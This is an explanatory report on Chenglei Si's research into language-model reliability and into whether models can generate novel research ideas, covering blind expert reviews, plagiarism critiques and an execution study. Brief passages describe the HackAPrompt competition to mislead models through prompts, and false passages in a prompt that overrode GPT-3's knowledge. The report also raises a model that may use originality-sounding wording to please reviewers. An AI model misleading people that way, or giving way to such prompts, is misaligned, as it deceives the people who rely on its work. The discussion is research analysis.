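# Chenglei Si on whether language models can generate novel research ideas

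## Who is Chenglei Si, and what led to the work on automating research?

Chenglei Si is a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies whether artificial intelligence can do research, particularly research on artificial intelligence itself. In Si's best-known experiment, from 2024, experts scored research proposals without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. Before that, Si worked mostly on how far people can rely on what language models produce.

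Si was an undergraduate at the University of Maryland, advised by Jordan Boyd-Graber, and interned at Microsoft during that time. In 2023 Si began a PhD at Stanford, advised by Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, in the group for natural language processing (NLP), which studies how computers can handle human language. Stanford Data Science lists Si as a third-year student. On a personal homepage, Si reports splitting the working week between language models and studies of people, and taking on only one or two projects a year, preferably risky ones. Si is also a founding member, though not one of the eight co-founders, of Recursive, a start-up that launched publicly in May 2026 at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, leads the company, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Amazon, which has a multi-year computing agreement with Recursive, describes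 the product as AI that runs experiments on how to improve itself safely.

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that generates text or code in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Researchers who study prompting try to get better results from a model by changing its prompts. In this report, ideation means writing a research proposal before anyone runs an experiment, and execution means turning the proposal into working code, experiments and results. A difference between two groups is statistically significant if it would be unlikely to appear by chance if the groups did not really differ.

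### Early work on reliability

Si's broadest work on reliability came out of the Microsoft internship. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) tried to make OpenAI's GPT-3, a popular language model at the time, more reliable through the prompt alone. A typical prompt contained eight or sixteen worked examples followed by the new question. They compared GPT-3 with smaller models, such as RoBERTa, that had been trained for each specific task.

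The first tests measured generalization, or how well the models handled material unlike their examples. In reading comprehension on unfamiliar kinds of text, GPT-3 scored 77.2 and RoBERTa 62.1. Oddly, GPT-3 scored the same whether its examples came from the familiar texts or the unfamiliar ones, perhaps because the examples mainly show what the task is. On questions deliberately reworded to mislead, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 51.7%, and GPT-3's from 84.2% to 69.3%. GPT-3's accuracy also fell less on a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat a shortcut based on shared words, but RoBERTa still scored slightly higher, at 77.1% against 75.3%.

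GPT-3's social bias depended heavily on which examples were in the prompt. In one test, GPT-3 had to identify whom a pronoun referred to in sentences that either fit or defied stereotypes about occupations. With a balanced set of examples, it was 8.1 percentage points more accurate on the harder sentences that fit the stereotypes than on those that defied them. With sixteen examples that all fit the stereotypes, the gap grew to 51 points.

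Si and colleagues also tried adding a plain instruction to a prompt full of stereotyped answers, asking the model to treat people equally and to choose "unknown" when the evidence was insufficient. Accuracy on questions with no determinable answer rose from 2.6% to 96.6%, but accuracy on questions that did have an answer fell from 97.3% to 51.5%. The instruction seems to have pushed the model towards "unknown" even when the text gave the answer.

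Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The team measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to its answer, and by how often its most common answer came up in ten attempts. GPT-3 tended to be overconfident, but answers with higher confidence scores were still more likely to be right. On one set of factual questions, it got 40.5% right overall and 83.1% right among the tenth of answers with the highest probability, so a user could accept the most confident answers and check the rest by hand.

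To study factuality, the team tested whether text in the prompt could override what GPT-3 had learned in training. They collected questions that GPT-3 already answered correctly, then gave it passages in which they had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. GPT-3 followed the passage about 85% of the time, compared with 33% for an older system built for the task. This helps when the model's information is out of date and the passage is right, but a false passage could mislead the model just as easily. Adding genuine Wikipedia passages to the prompt raised the share of exactly correct answers on one question set from 20.2% to 34%.

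It is hard to say how much of this was due to prompting, because GPT-3 also differed from the other models in size, training data and design. Si and colleagues did not determine the cause, and they warned readers not to conclude that GPT-3 was ready for deployment.

### Why people trusted wrong explanations

Even a fairly reliable model is a hazard if readers cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can do this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. They recruited 80 people online and asked each to judge 20 claims true or false. Half of the claims were true, and all came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia to fool other people.

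Sixteen participants saw only the claims. Another sixteen also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program found. A further sixteen read a short explanation from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, stating whether the claim was true and why. The last two groups were used to test possible remedies. One read two ChatGPT explanations side by side, arguing for and against the claim, and the other read the Wikipedia paragraphs together with the single explanation. ChatGPT wrote its explanations with the same paragraphs in its prompt, which raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 59.5% to 78%.

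Overall, participants were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with Wikipedia paragraphs, and 74% with a ChatGPT explanation. The one-point difference between paragraphs and explanations was not significant, but participants were significantly faster with explanations, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. Still, copying ChatGPT's verdict every time would have scored about 78%, so the participants' own judgement added nothing on balance.

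The picture changes once the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where the single explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Single ChatGPT explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and single explanation | 87% | 43% |

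People who saw a wrong explanation did worse than chance, and worse than people who had no help. Some of the drop came from the claims themselves, since the ones ChatGPT got wrong were harder for everybody, but difficulty cannot explain why people with help were less accurate than people without it.

Si and colleagues had asked participants to write down how they reached each decision. Participants most often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted from the Wikipedia paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the subject and so took ChatGPT's word for it. Explanations looked convincing even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. People also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they were not stopping to examine the doubtful cases. They did not feel unsure of their wrong judgements either, with average confidence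 above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Participants who caught an error most often did so because the explanation contradicted itself (40.7% of such cases). For example, ChatGPT was given the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false, then said that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A participant noticed that this explanation supported the claim. Looking for contradictions is a weak safeguard, because it can't catch an explanation that is wrong but coherent.

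Neither remedy did better than the Wikipedia paragraphs alone. Showing both sides of the argument raised accuracy on the badly explained claims from 35% to 56%, but lowered it on the well explained ones from 87% to 73%. Readers had to choose between two fluent arguments, and they mostly chose whichever sounded stronger. For instance, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers by number of wins. He ranks fifth, but ChatGPT's argument for the claim simply gave his rank as third, and some participants believed it.

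Adding the paragraphs to the single explanation took the longest, at 2.7 minutes per claim, and raised accuracy on the badly explained claims only from 35% to 43%. The paper's introduction says both remedies significantly reduced over-reliance, but in the paper's own test, the improvement from this one was not statistically significant (p = 0.15, against a threshold of 0.05).

Each figure in the right-hand column rests on a small sample, roughly 70 judgements by 16 people, because ChatGPT was wrong on about a fifth of the claims. The model is also long out of date. A more accurate model would give people fewer wrong explanations to trust, but nothing in the experiment suggests that people would catch more of those that remained.

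### Web pages and a public competition

Computer code is easier to check than an explanation because one can run it and look at the result. *Design2Code* (2024), another of Si's projects, made use of this by asking models to write code that would reproduce a web page from a screenshot. Earlier attempts had relied on simple or artificial pages with a narrow range of layouts, so the team collected real ones from a large public archive of web text. They also assembled 80 especially hard examples and used them to compare GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading commercial models of 2024.

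The team called the task a long-standing unsolved problem. Companies now use such systems in production. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites enterprise reports of pipelines that turn a design into code that runs in users' browsers.

Si also worked on *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), which describes a public competition to mislead language models through prompts. More than 2,800 people submitted over 600,000 attempts. The results showed that the models' weakness to such prompts is systemic, so developers cannot count on their written instructions to prevail over what a user types.

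All this early work tested models from 2022 to 2024, which are several generations behind those of late 2026, so its scores are weak evidence of what a current system can do. The finding about over-reliance remains more relevant, since it concerns readers as much as models.

### The turn to automated research

In an interview recorded on 1 October 2024 for The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Can AIs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si recalled arriving at Stanford wanting to do something different for the PhD. Language models were quickly improving at reasoning, mathematics and coding, which seemed to make new applications possible. Si had already done research for years, and automating it looked like the most exciting application, with large practical consequences for the whole field. Si's advisers liked the plan, and work began in the autumn of 2023. Si described these motives in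 retrospect, after the first results were out.

The idea came partly from earlier work on self-improving AI. Si reasoned that if AI systems keep getting better, they may eventually become smarter than the people who build them, and it is unclear how those people could then keep improving them. A possible answer is to let the AI propose new ideas and improve itself. The podcast's host connected this with an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces still better AI. Si agreed that this was roughly the vision, but said Hashimoto had warned that the phrase would sound too aggressive in an academic setting.

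Si had also read *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Si particularly remembered its forecast that around 2028 it would be possible to automate the work of Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper. A lab that had done this could run many copies of the automated researcher, which would enormously increase AI's capacity to improve itself.

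Radford was not a useful baseline for the models of 2024, however. "There's only one Alec in the whole AI field," Si said, and he proposed average PhD students as a more reasonable baseline. They are experts in the task, and a study can recruit many of them. Comparing models with them also gives the scores a reference point and can show how far models have come at a given date, which a forecast about 2028 can't do. The choice limits what the result can prove, because a model that matched an average PhD student at proposing projects might still be far from replacing Radford.

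The baseline was modest, but Si wanted to see whether one could "automate the entire research process rather than just build some assistant tools". Si said the work was also inspired by the tools that researchers in human-computer interaction had spent years building to assist scientists, for example to search the literature. When asked about moments of real discovery by a machine, Si's standard was a system that thinks up an idea, carries it out unaided, submits the paper to a top conference and wins the best-paper award.

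Nobody could test all of that in 2024. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Si made clear that he thought the hardest part was judging whether research is any good, which even peer review at the main conferences does imperfectly. He therefore began with ideation, had human experts do all the judging, and left automated execution for later. Building the program that generated the ideas took two or three months, while recruiting people and running the human study took about eight. The reviewers would be in a similar position to the fact-checkers in 2023, judging fluent writing with no experiment yet to show whether it was right.

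## Did experts judge AI research ideas better than human ones?

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts gave AI proposals clearly higher novelty scores than human ones in blind reviews. The AI proposals had no clear lead on feasibility, and they led in overall quality only when Si picked them by hand. The authors disclosed that Si had expected AI to win, while Yang and Hashimoto had expected no difference.

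### How people and the agent produced their ideas

Every proposal was for prompting research. The team chose this field because its projects need little computing hardware, so other researchers could carry out the ideas later. The seven topics were social bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factuality, mathematics, and measuring a model's uncertainty. The team matched each human proposal with an AI proposal on the same topic, because otherwise a difference in scores might only have shown that reviewers preferred some topics.

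The human proposals came from 49 researchers, 36 of them PhD students. The 49 had written an average of 12 papers each. Each had ten days to write one proposal for $300, and the five with the best review scores earned another $1,000. The researchers reported spending an average of 5.5 hours on their proposals. The team asked them not to use AI tools, and rejected a fiftieth proposal that was essentially a paraphrase of an existing abstract. The researchers and the AI worked from the same instructions and sample proposal, and the same template, with sections for the problem, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan.

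The AI proposals came from an ideation agent, a program built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, the agent collected up to 120 papers from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and Claude scored them for relevance. Claude then wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas. Its prompt included six examples the team summarized from published papers and, half the time, ten of the retrieved papers. The prompt also listed the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them.

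Next, the agent removed duplicates. A smaller model converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which the agent used to calculate how similar any two ideas were. The agent dropped any idea that scored above 0.8 for similarity to an earlier one. Claude expanded the rest into full proposals and filtered out those that matched an existing paper or that a typical academic lab couldn't carry out. This last filter removed only about 1%.

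The agent ranked the remaining proposals with a Swiss-system tournament, a format used in chess. In each of five rounds, Claude compared pairs of proposals with similar scores so far, and the one it judged better earned a point. No proposal was eliminated, so a good one could lose early to an even better one and still finish near the top. The team used comparisons because Claude and other models were bad at predicting review scores directly.

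The AI ideas were the proposals the agent ranked highest. Because that ranking was far from perfect, the team added another set, 49 of the agent's proposals that Si chose by hand, to estimate how good the agent's best work was. Si told The Cognitive Revolution that he chose them without looking at the agent's ranking. Only 17 of his choices were also in the agent's top 49 (one table in the paper gives 18). The scores for this set therefore reflect both the AI's writing and an expert's judgment in selecting from it.

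### The blind reviews

People and language models write differently, and reviewers might have favoured one style. The team therefore had a language model edit every proposal into the same academic style, with instructions to change only wording and formatting. Si then checked that each human proposal had kept its content. In a small test, experts tried to tell the edited AI proposals from the human ones and were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

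The team recruited 79 reviewers, mostly PhD students and postdocs, and paid them $25 per review. Twenty-four of them had also written proposals, but nobody reviewed their own proposal or one from their own institution. Each proposal had two to four reviewers. Together, the reviewers wrote 298 reviews and spent an average of 32 minutes on each. In 80 reviews, they linked to existing papers to show why an idea was not new.

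Reviewers scored ideas from 1 to 10 on novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. The form defined the scores. For novelty, a 5 meant that the idea differed from existing work but not by enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant that it probably differed by enough. For feasibility, reviewers judged whether a typical PhD student could do the project in one or two months, and for effectiveness, whether the method would beat existing ones.

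| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

No set averaged 6 overall, the score for an idea just good enough for a major conference.

### Was the novelty difference real?

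Si and colleagues tested the difference in scores in three ways. First, they counted every review as a separate data point. Because two reviews of the same idea are not independent, they also averaged the reviews of each idea and compared the 49 averages in one set with the 49 in another. Finally, they allowed for harsh and generous reviewers. Si had noticed some who seemed to dislike prompting research and gave everything a 2 or 3. For each of the 70 reviewers who had scored both human ideas and the agent's top-ranked ones, the team compared the reviewer's average score for the AI ideas with their average for the human ideas. In this test, the AI ideas scored 0.94 points higher on novelty.

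The test by idea is easy to follow by hand. Human ideas averaged 4.86 for novelty and AI ideas 5.62, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.20. (A standard error estimates how much an average would vary if one repeated the study with a fresh sample.) The difference divided by its own standard error is

(5.62 − 4.86) / √(0.18² + 0.20²) = 0.76 / 0.27 ≈ 2.8.

If the two sets did not differ, a gap this large in either direction would turn up about 0.6% of the time. But the team compared five kinds of score, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large gap by chance. The usual fix, a Bonferroni correction, multiplies the probability by five. The result is about 0.03, the figure in the paper, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

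The novelty advantage was significant in all three tests, both for the agent's top-ranked ideas and for Si's picks. Si said that he and his advisers had agreed to drop the claim if any test failed. This matters because Si expected the result and had picked one of the sets of ideas himself.

The other advantages were less consistent. On excitement, the agent's top-ranked ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones when the scores were compared by review or by reviewer, but not by idea (p = 0.08). Si's picks from the agent's ideas scored significantly higher in all three tests. On overall quality, the top-ranked ideas never had a significant lead, and Si's picks had one in two of the three tests.

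The study found no significant difference in feasibility between AI and human ideas in any of its tests, though it is commonly summarised as showing that AI ideas are more novel but less feasible. Human ideas scored 6.61 for feasibility and AI ideas 6.34, and a gap that large would appear by chance roughly three times in ten. The study can't rule out a real weakness either, because the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.8 points in favour of the human ideas to 0.2 in favour of the AI ones. The abstract of *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, encouraged the common summary by describing the AI ideas as "slightly weaker on feasibility". Later papers repeat the claim, including *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), which cites the study for AI ideas being "often less feasible".

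Si also told the podcast that when he ranked all the ideas by overall score, nine of the top ten were AI-made. But the pool contained 81 AI ideas, counting those that appeared in both AI sets only once, and 49 human ones. Ten ideas drawn at random would include about six by AI, and would include nine or more about 5% of the time. The ranking is therefore consistent with the main result but adds little evidence for it.

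In their written comments, reviewers often called AI ideas original but complained that the proposals were vague about implementation, used datasets that did not suit the task, or left out obvious comparisons. One AI proposal required retraining BLOOM, whose 176 billion parameters make it too large for most academic labs to retrain. Human ideas were more often small extensions of known techniques. One reviewer wrote of a human idea, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work." Reviewers seem to have cared more about originality than practicality, since their overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly with feasibility (0.10).

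Si, who had read all the ideas, found the AI ones "almost weird" and less grounded in existing work. He liked one for measuring a model's confidence. The model would write many different answers to a question, and a program would map which answers supported or contradicted each other. Answers near the center of that map would count as more reliable. Si thought this could be a more sophisticated version of taking the most common answer, but nobody had tested it yet.

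### The agent repeated itself

The agent was meant to generate far more ideas than a person would and keep the best. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 seed ideas on each topic were distinct. The number of distinct ideas levelled off as the agent generated more, so continuing would mostly have produced repeats.

Even 200 may be too high. Two seed ideas were called "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting". Both involved prompting a model to consider several possible answers at once, by loose analogy with quantum physics. Their similarity score was 0.77, just under the cut-off, so the agent did not treat them as duplicates.

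Repetition also made the ideas expensive. Si estimated that each distinct idea cost a couple of dollars. Altogether, the team spent slightly more on running models than the roughly $30,000 it paid people.

Si was not sure whether the limit came from the model or the topics, since a narrow topic may only allow so many ideas. He also said the team had made only a simple attempt to prevent repeats. Later work suggests that the type of model matters. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 models and AI systems propose hypotheses based on recent papers. Models that answer directly, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, tended to produce similar hypotheses, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, covered a wider range. But in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), ideas from several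 AI agents were still more alike than human papers in the same research areas, scoring 0.554 on a measure of breadth, compared with 0.599 for the human papers.

### AI judges did little better than chance

The agent also relied on Claude to recognize good ideas. To test how well AI judges can do this, Si and colleagues took the quarter of all ideas with the highest review scores and the quarter with the lowest, and measured how often each judge put an idea in the correct group. Guessing would score 50%. Claude did best, scoring 53.3% when it compared ideas in pairs. GPT-4o scored 45% with the same method, and the automated reviewer from *The AI Scientist*, a 2024 system for automating research, scored 43.3%.

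The reviewers did not agree much with each other either. When the team split each idea's reviewers into two groups and ran a similar test, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time. That is only 2.8 percentage points above Claude, or about two ideas in a sample this small, so it is weak evidence that people are better judges than Claude. It also shows that a single reviewer's opinion of an unexecuted idea is unreliable. This affects the novelty result less, because that result averages many reviews and random disagreement doesn't favour AI or human ideas.

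Claude had looked far more capable when the team was building the agent. Given pairs of ICLR 2024 submissions, one accepted and one rejected, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The team had rewritten these submissions as proposals, but they still described finished projects, and knowing which methods had worked probably influenced what their authors wrote. Human reviewers show a similar drop, from 71.9% agreement on ICLR 2024 submissions about language models to 56.1% on the proposals in the study. Judging an idea before anyone has tried it seems to be much harder for both Claude and human reviewers.

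Newer AI models still have trouble judging novelty. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on ideas that experts had scored for novelty from 1 to 5. The models mostly answered 3 or 4 and rarely identified the most or least novel ideas. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that AI judges consistently rated AI-written research questions as highly novel when human experts did not.

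Training AI judges on expert ratings seems to bring them closer to expert opinion. Bao and colleagues collected ratings of AI hypotheses from 6,749 scientists, and none of the standard AI judges they tried had a correlation above 0.35 with those ratings. They then trained a fairly small model on the ratings. In 69% of pairs of biology hypotheses, it picked the one a scientist had rated more novel. For comparison, two conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time.

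### Was it a fair contest?

The human ideas were not the writers' best. In a survey after the study, 37 of the 49 writers said they had come up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. Si accepted this criticism, though he had chosen average PhD students as the baseline. The selection was also uneven, because each person submitted one idea while the agent submitted the winners of a tournament. But Claude judged the proposals poorly, so the tournament may not have helped much.

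Si and colleagues planned a harder test, which would compare the quality of AI ideas with that of papers accepted at EMNLP 2024, a leading NLP conference, and check how much the two overlapped. In July 2024, before the conference announced its papers, they generated AI ideas on 23 of its topics and registered their analysis plan. In the October interview, Si said they were still thinking about the comparison, and the team does not appear to have published a result.

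Other researchers have since made similar comparisons. In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026), a language model ranked AI ideas below those in accepted ICLR 2025 papers and above those in rejected ones, but people still need to confirm that ranking. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared papers and AI proposals about automated research. It found that human papers from 2026 repeated an approach from earlier literature many times more often than the AI proposals did, partly because research groups often build on their own previous work. This fits Si's impression that AI ideas stray further from what people normally publish, but it doesn't make them better.

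Critics also objected that the study covered only research on prompting. Si and colleagues replied that their method should work in other fields, although the results might differ. Bao and colleagues did find that scientists rated AI hypotheses in social science as less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than those in biology, medicine or chemistry. Their study included no human hypotheses for comparison, so it can't show in which fields AI would do better than people.

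The hardest objection to dismiss is that the AI ideas may only have sounded novel. The podcast's host asked whether a model that had learned to please people might use words that suggest originality, whatever the underlying idea. Si said that the team had not fully ruled this out. The worry is more concrete because the model that edited the proposals for style was instructed not to rename any methods, so a reviewer would still have seen a name like "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting". The AI proposals were also longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones, and an edit limited to wording and formatting would not have changed this difference much.

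Si planned to analyse the word choices, but thought only carrying out the ideas could settle the matter. When he and his colleagues did so in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the AI ideas were no longer rated above the human ones.

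## Did the AI ideas prove original, and did they work?

The reviewers in the 2024 study spent about half an hour on each proposal and had no particular reason to suspect copying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to presume that AI-written research documents copied earlier work, and to look for the source. The experts found that 24% of the 50 documents either paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from existing work, and the source papers' authors confirmed these cases. Including the unconfirmed cases raised the share to 36%.

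### The search for copying

Thirty-six of the documents came from the code that Si's team released. Twelve experts each picked the three proposals closest to their own expertise from a set of five, and often spent more than an hour on a single proposal. The other 14 documents were published examples from Si's agent and from *The AI Scientist*. Experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched an existing one step by step). A score of 4 meant the idea was pieced together from methods in earlier papers.

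Twelve documents had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. Another 16 partly overlapped with earlier work, and two were completely original. None of the borrowed documents credited its sources. The word "plagiarism" in the paper's title usually suggests a writer who knows the source. Nobody showed that the model did, but an idea that someone has already published isn't new either way.

The prompt for Si's agent told Claude not to copy or build on the retrieved papers, and a later step compared each proposal with existing work. To test how well such checks work, Gupta and Pruthi had a model write 480 proposals that each copied one paper. They tried to detect the copying with language models, with a literature-search system called OpenScholar, and with Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker. None was accurate enough unless the researchers supplied the source paper, so the hard part was finding that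 paper. This may explain why the agent's filter removed so few proposals.

### An idea with a likely source

One of the AI proposals that Si and colleagues printed in full was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a method for estimating how much to trust a model's answer. The model first solves a problem five times, with different prompts and settings. It then compares every pair of solutions to check whether they support each other. A program builds a graph in which each solution is a point and each link shows how strongly two solutions agree. Solutions with strong links to many others get a high "resonance" score, and a final step converts the score into a level of uncertainty.

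The proposal's example is a train that travels at 60 miles per hour for 2.5 hours. Three solutions get an answer of 150 miles by different methods, and each supports the other two. The resonance score is 0.95, and the uncertainty is 0.05.

Gupta and Pruthi matched this proposal to a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, which also compares several answers to the same question and uses a graph of their agreement to measure uncertainty. Three reviewers in the 2024 study had given the proposal a 6 for novelty, enough for a new paper. All three noticed that it resembled older methods that check whether a model's answers agree. One searched for earlier versions, found none, and wrote, "I have not seen the idea of constructing resonance graph", although Lin and colleagues had already published that idea.

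Si may have missed the resemblance too. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, he praised an idea for measuring confidence that appears to be this one. He didn't name it, but he said it was one of the examples in the paper.

### How far the copying result goes

Telling experts to presume copying makes them more likely to find it. The written instructions also stated the hypothesis and asked the experts to support it. Gupta and Pruthi defended this by comparing it to debugging, where someone who assumes a program has bugs will find more of them, and others can then confirm the bugs are real. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a bug is usually either there or not, while overlap between two methods is a matter of degree. Source authors lowered the experts' score by one point in 33.3% of cases and by two or more points in 22.2%. The confirmed figure of 24% accounts for those corrections,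 so it is much more reliable than the 36%.

Gupta and Pruthi called 24% a lower bound because a second expert might have found sources that the first one missed. But a second expert might also have disagreed with some of the matches. Gupta was one of the 13 experts. Before the main study, he examined ten of the published examples and gave six of them a 4 or 5. Those scores went into the total after the source authors adjusted them.

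The bigger problem is that nobody searched human proposals in the same way. When a peer reviewer raised this, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model extract plagiarism complaints from old conference reviews. Depending on the conference, reviewers had made serious complaints about 0.8% to 6.3% of human papers. But those reviewers had not set out to find copying. If ordinary reviewers overlook it, as Gupta and Pruthi argue they did in 2024, they probably overlooked some in human papers too.

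The study therefore shows that experts can rate an AI idea as novel when it isn't, but it can't show that AI ideas are less original than human ones. Testing that would require giving the 49 human proposals from 2024 the same hour-long search.

Si does not appear to have replied publicly, although Gupta and Pruthi thank him for sharing code and answering questions. His execution study came out a few months later and does not cite their paper. The *AI Scientist* team argued in response that many of the missing citations were omissions that human authors commonly make too.

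Later work has not settled the question. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents build on each other's papers. Its developers ran the abstracts of their best AI papers through three plagiarism detectors and found no plagiarism, but when they read the papers, they found mostly variations on existing algorithms. Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, had six experts rate proposals from five newer AI workflows. The two best averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, while a simpler workflow, in which a model criticised and revised its own draft, averaged 2.17. Each average rests on only six ratings, and the experts saw no human proposals. No one checked the proposals for copying, so the high scores are open to the same doubt as those from 2024.

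### Carrying out the ideas

An idea's originality does not determine whether it works. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited researchers to turn proposals from the 2024 study into finished projects. Participants named their preferred topics, and the team randomly assigned each a human or an AI idea from those topics, so nobody could pick the more promising ideas. Participants did not know whether a person or an AI had written theirs.

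Forty-three researchers finished their projects, 19 working from human ideas and 24 from AI ideas. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change the details of an experiment, but not the proposed method. Each submitted working code and a four-page paper. The team paid them $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and let them turn the project into their own publication. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews, four or five for each project.

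There is little sign that differences in effort or skill put the AI ideas at a disadvantage in the comparison. People carrying out human ideas worked longer, about 113 hours on average against 94, but people carrying out AI ideas knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers gave the two groups the same average score for code quality, 3.58 out of 5, and nearly the same score for how faithfully they had followed the original idea.

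The table compares each group's scores as proposals with its scores as finished projects, counting each idea once.

| Average score (1–10) | Human: proposal | Human: project | Change | AI: proposal | AI: project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
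| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

AI ideas fell significantly further than human ideas on all four scores, even after a correction for testing several scores at once. A difference this large would arise by chance 2.5% of the time for novelty and less than 0.5% of the time for each of the other three.

The AI ideas lost their advantage, but it is unclear whether they ended up worse than the human ones. Human projects finished ahead on every score, but none of these leads was significant when each idea counted once. In a weaker test, which counts each review separately, human projects had a significant lead on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, but not on novelty. Before the study, the team had registered the hypothesis that human and AI projects would score differently, and they acknowledged that they could not confirm it.

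The human and AI projects both averaged below 4 overall, and a 4 already meant rejection from a major conference. Some AI projects still scored reasonably well. Of eight projects that the team picked at random to print in full, the best came from a human idea and scored 5.3 overall. The second best, at 5.0, came from an AI idea for trimming irrelevant material from a model's input.

The fall in novelty scores also bears on the dispute about copying. The second set of reviewers could search for related work and compare it with a finished paper. They scored the AI ideas about a point lower for novelty, while the human ideas' scores stayed where they were. They could also count anything published before December 2024 as existing work, but that rule applied to the human ideas too. The difference fits the suspicion that the AI proposals had sounded newer than they were, though a lower novelty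 score is not evidence of copying.

### Why the AI scores fell

Si and his colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject and found that they had judged the proposals and the finished projects on different grounds. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea for reducing social bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", but added that the method might turn out to be useless. The finished project received an average overall score of 4.0.

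Almost every reviewer took the results into account once they were available. One AI method was hardly better than simply prompting the model to show empathy. Reviewers also noticed weaknesses in the experiments that they had rarely mentioned before, such as comparisons with only the simplest existing methods, missing analysis and high computing costs.

The tougher standard explains why scores would fall in general, but it does not fully explain why AI ideas fell further, since reviewers applied it to both groups. Most likely, reviewers had given the AI proposals more credit for results before anyone had tested them. AI proposals started more than a point ahead on expected effectiveness, and the experiments did not confirm that advantage.

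The experiments in the AI proposals were also harder to carry out as written. Participants changed the datasets in 18 of the 24 AI projects and 11 of the 19 human ones. They changed the measures of success in 13 AI projects and 5 human ones. One AI proposal called for a nonexistent dataset of ethical dilemmas.

Six AI proposals, and no human ones, planned to recruit people to judge the results, but participants used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. This removed one of the main attractions of an idea about adapting a model's answers to different cultures. A reviewer of the proposal had praised the plan to use native speakers, and a reviewer of the completed project complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. Such changes don't seem to explain why the AI ideas' scores fell, because the average falls became slightly larger when Si and his colleagues left out all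 six projects. On effectiveness, for example, the remaining AI ideas fell by 1.92 points instead of 1.88.

### How much of the fall was luck?

Regression to the mean could also have contributed. If a score is partly luck, ideas with unusually high scores will tend to score lower when someone else reviews them, even if the ideas haven't changed. The AI ideas in the execution study had started unusually high, averaging 6.00 for effectiveness as proposals, compared with 5.48 for all the agent's top-ranked ideas in 2024. The human ideas had started low, at 4.83 compared with 5.10.

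The following estimate is this report's own calculation. Suppose that these differences were entirely luck. With fresh reviewers, the AI ideas would then fall by 0.52 points and the human ideas would rise by 0.27, without anyone running an experiment. Together, that makes

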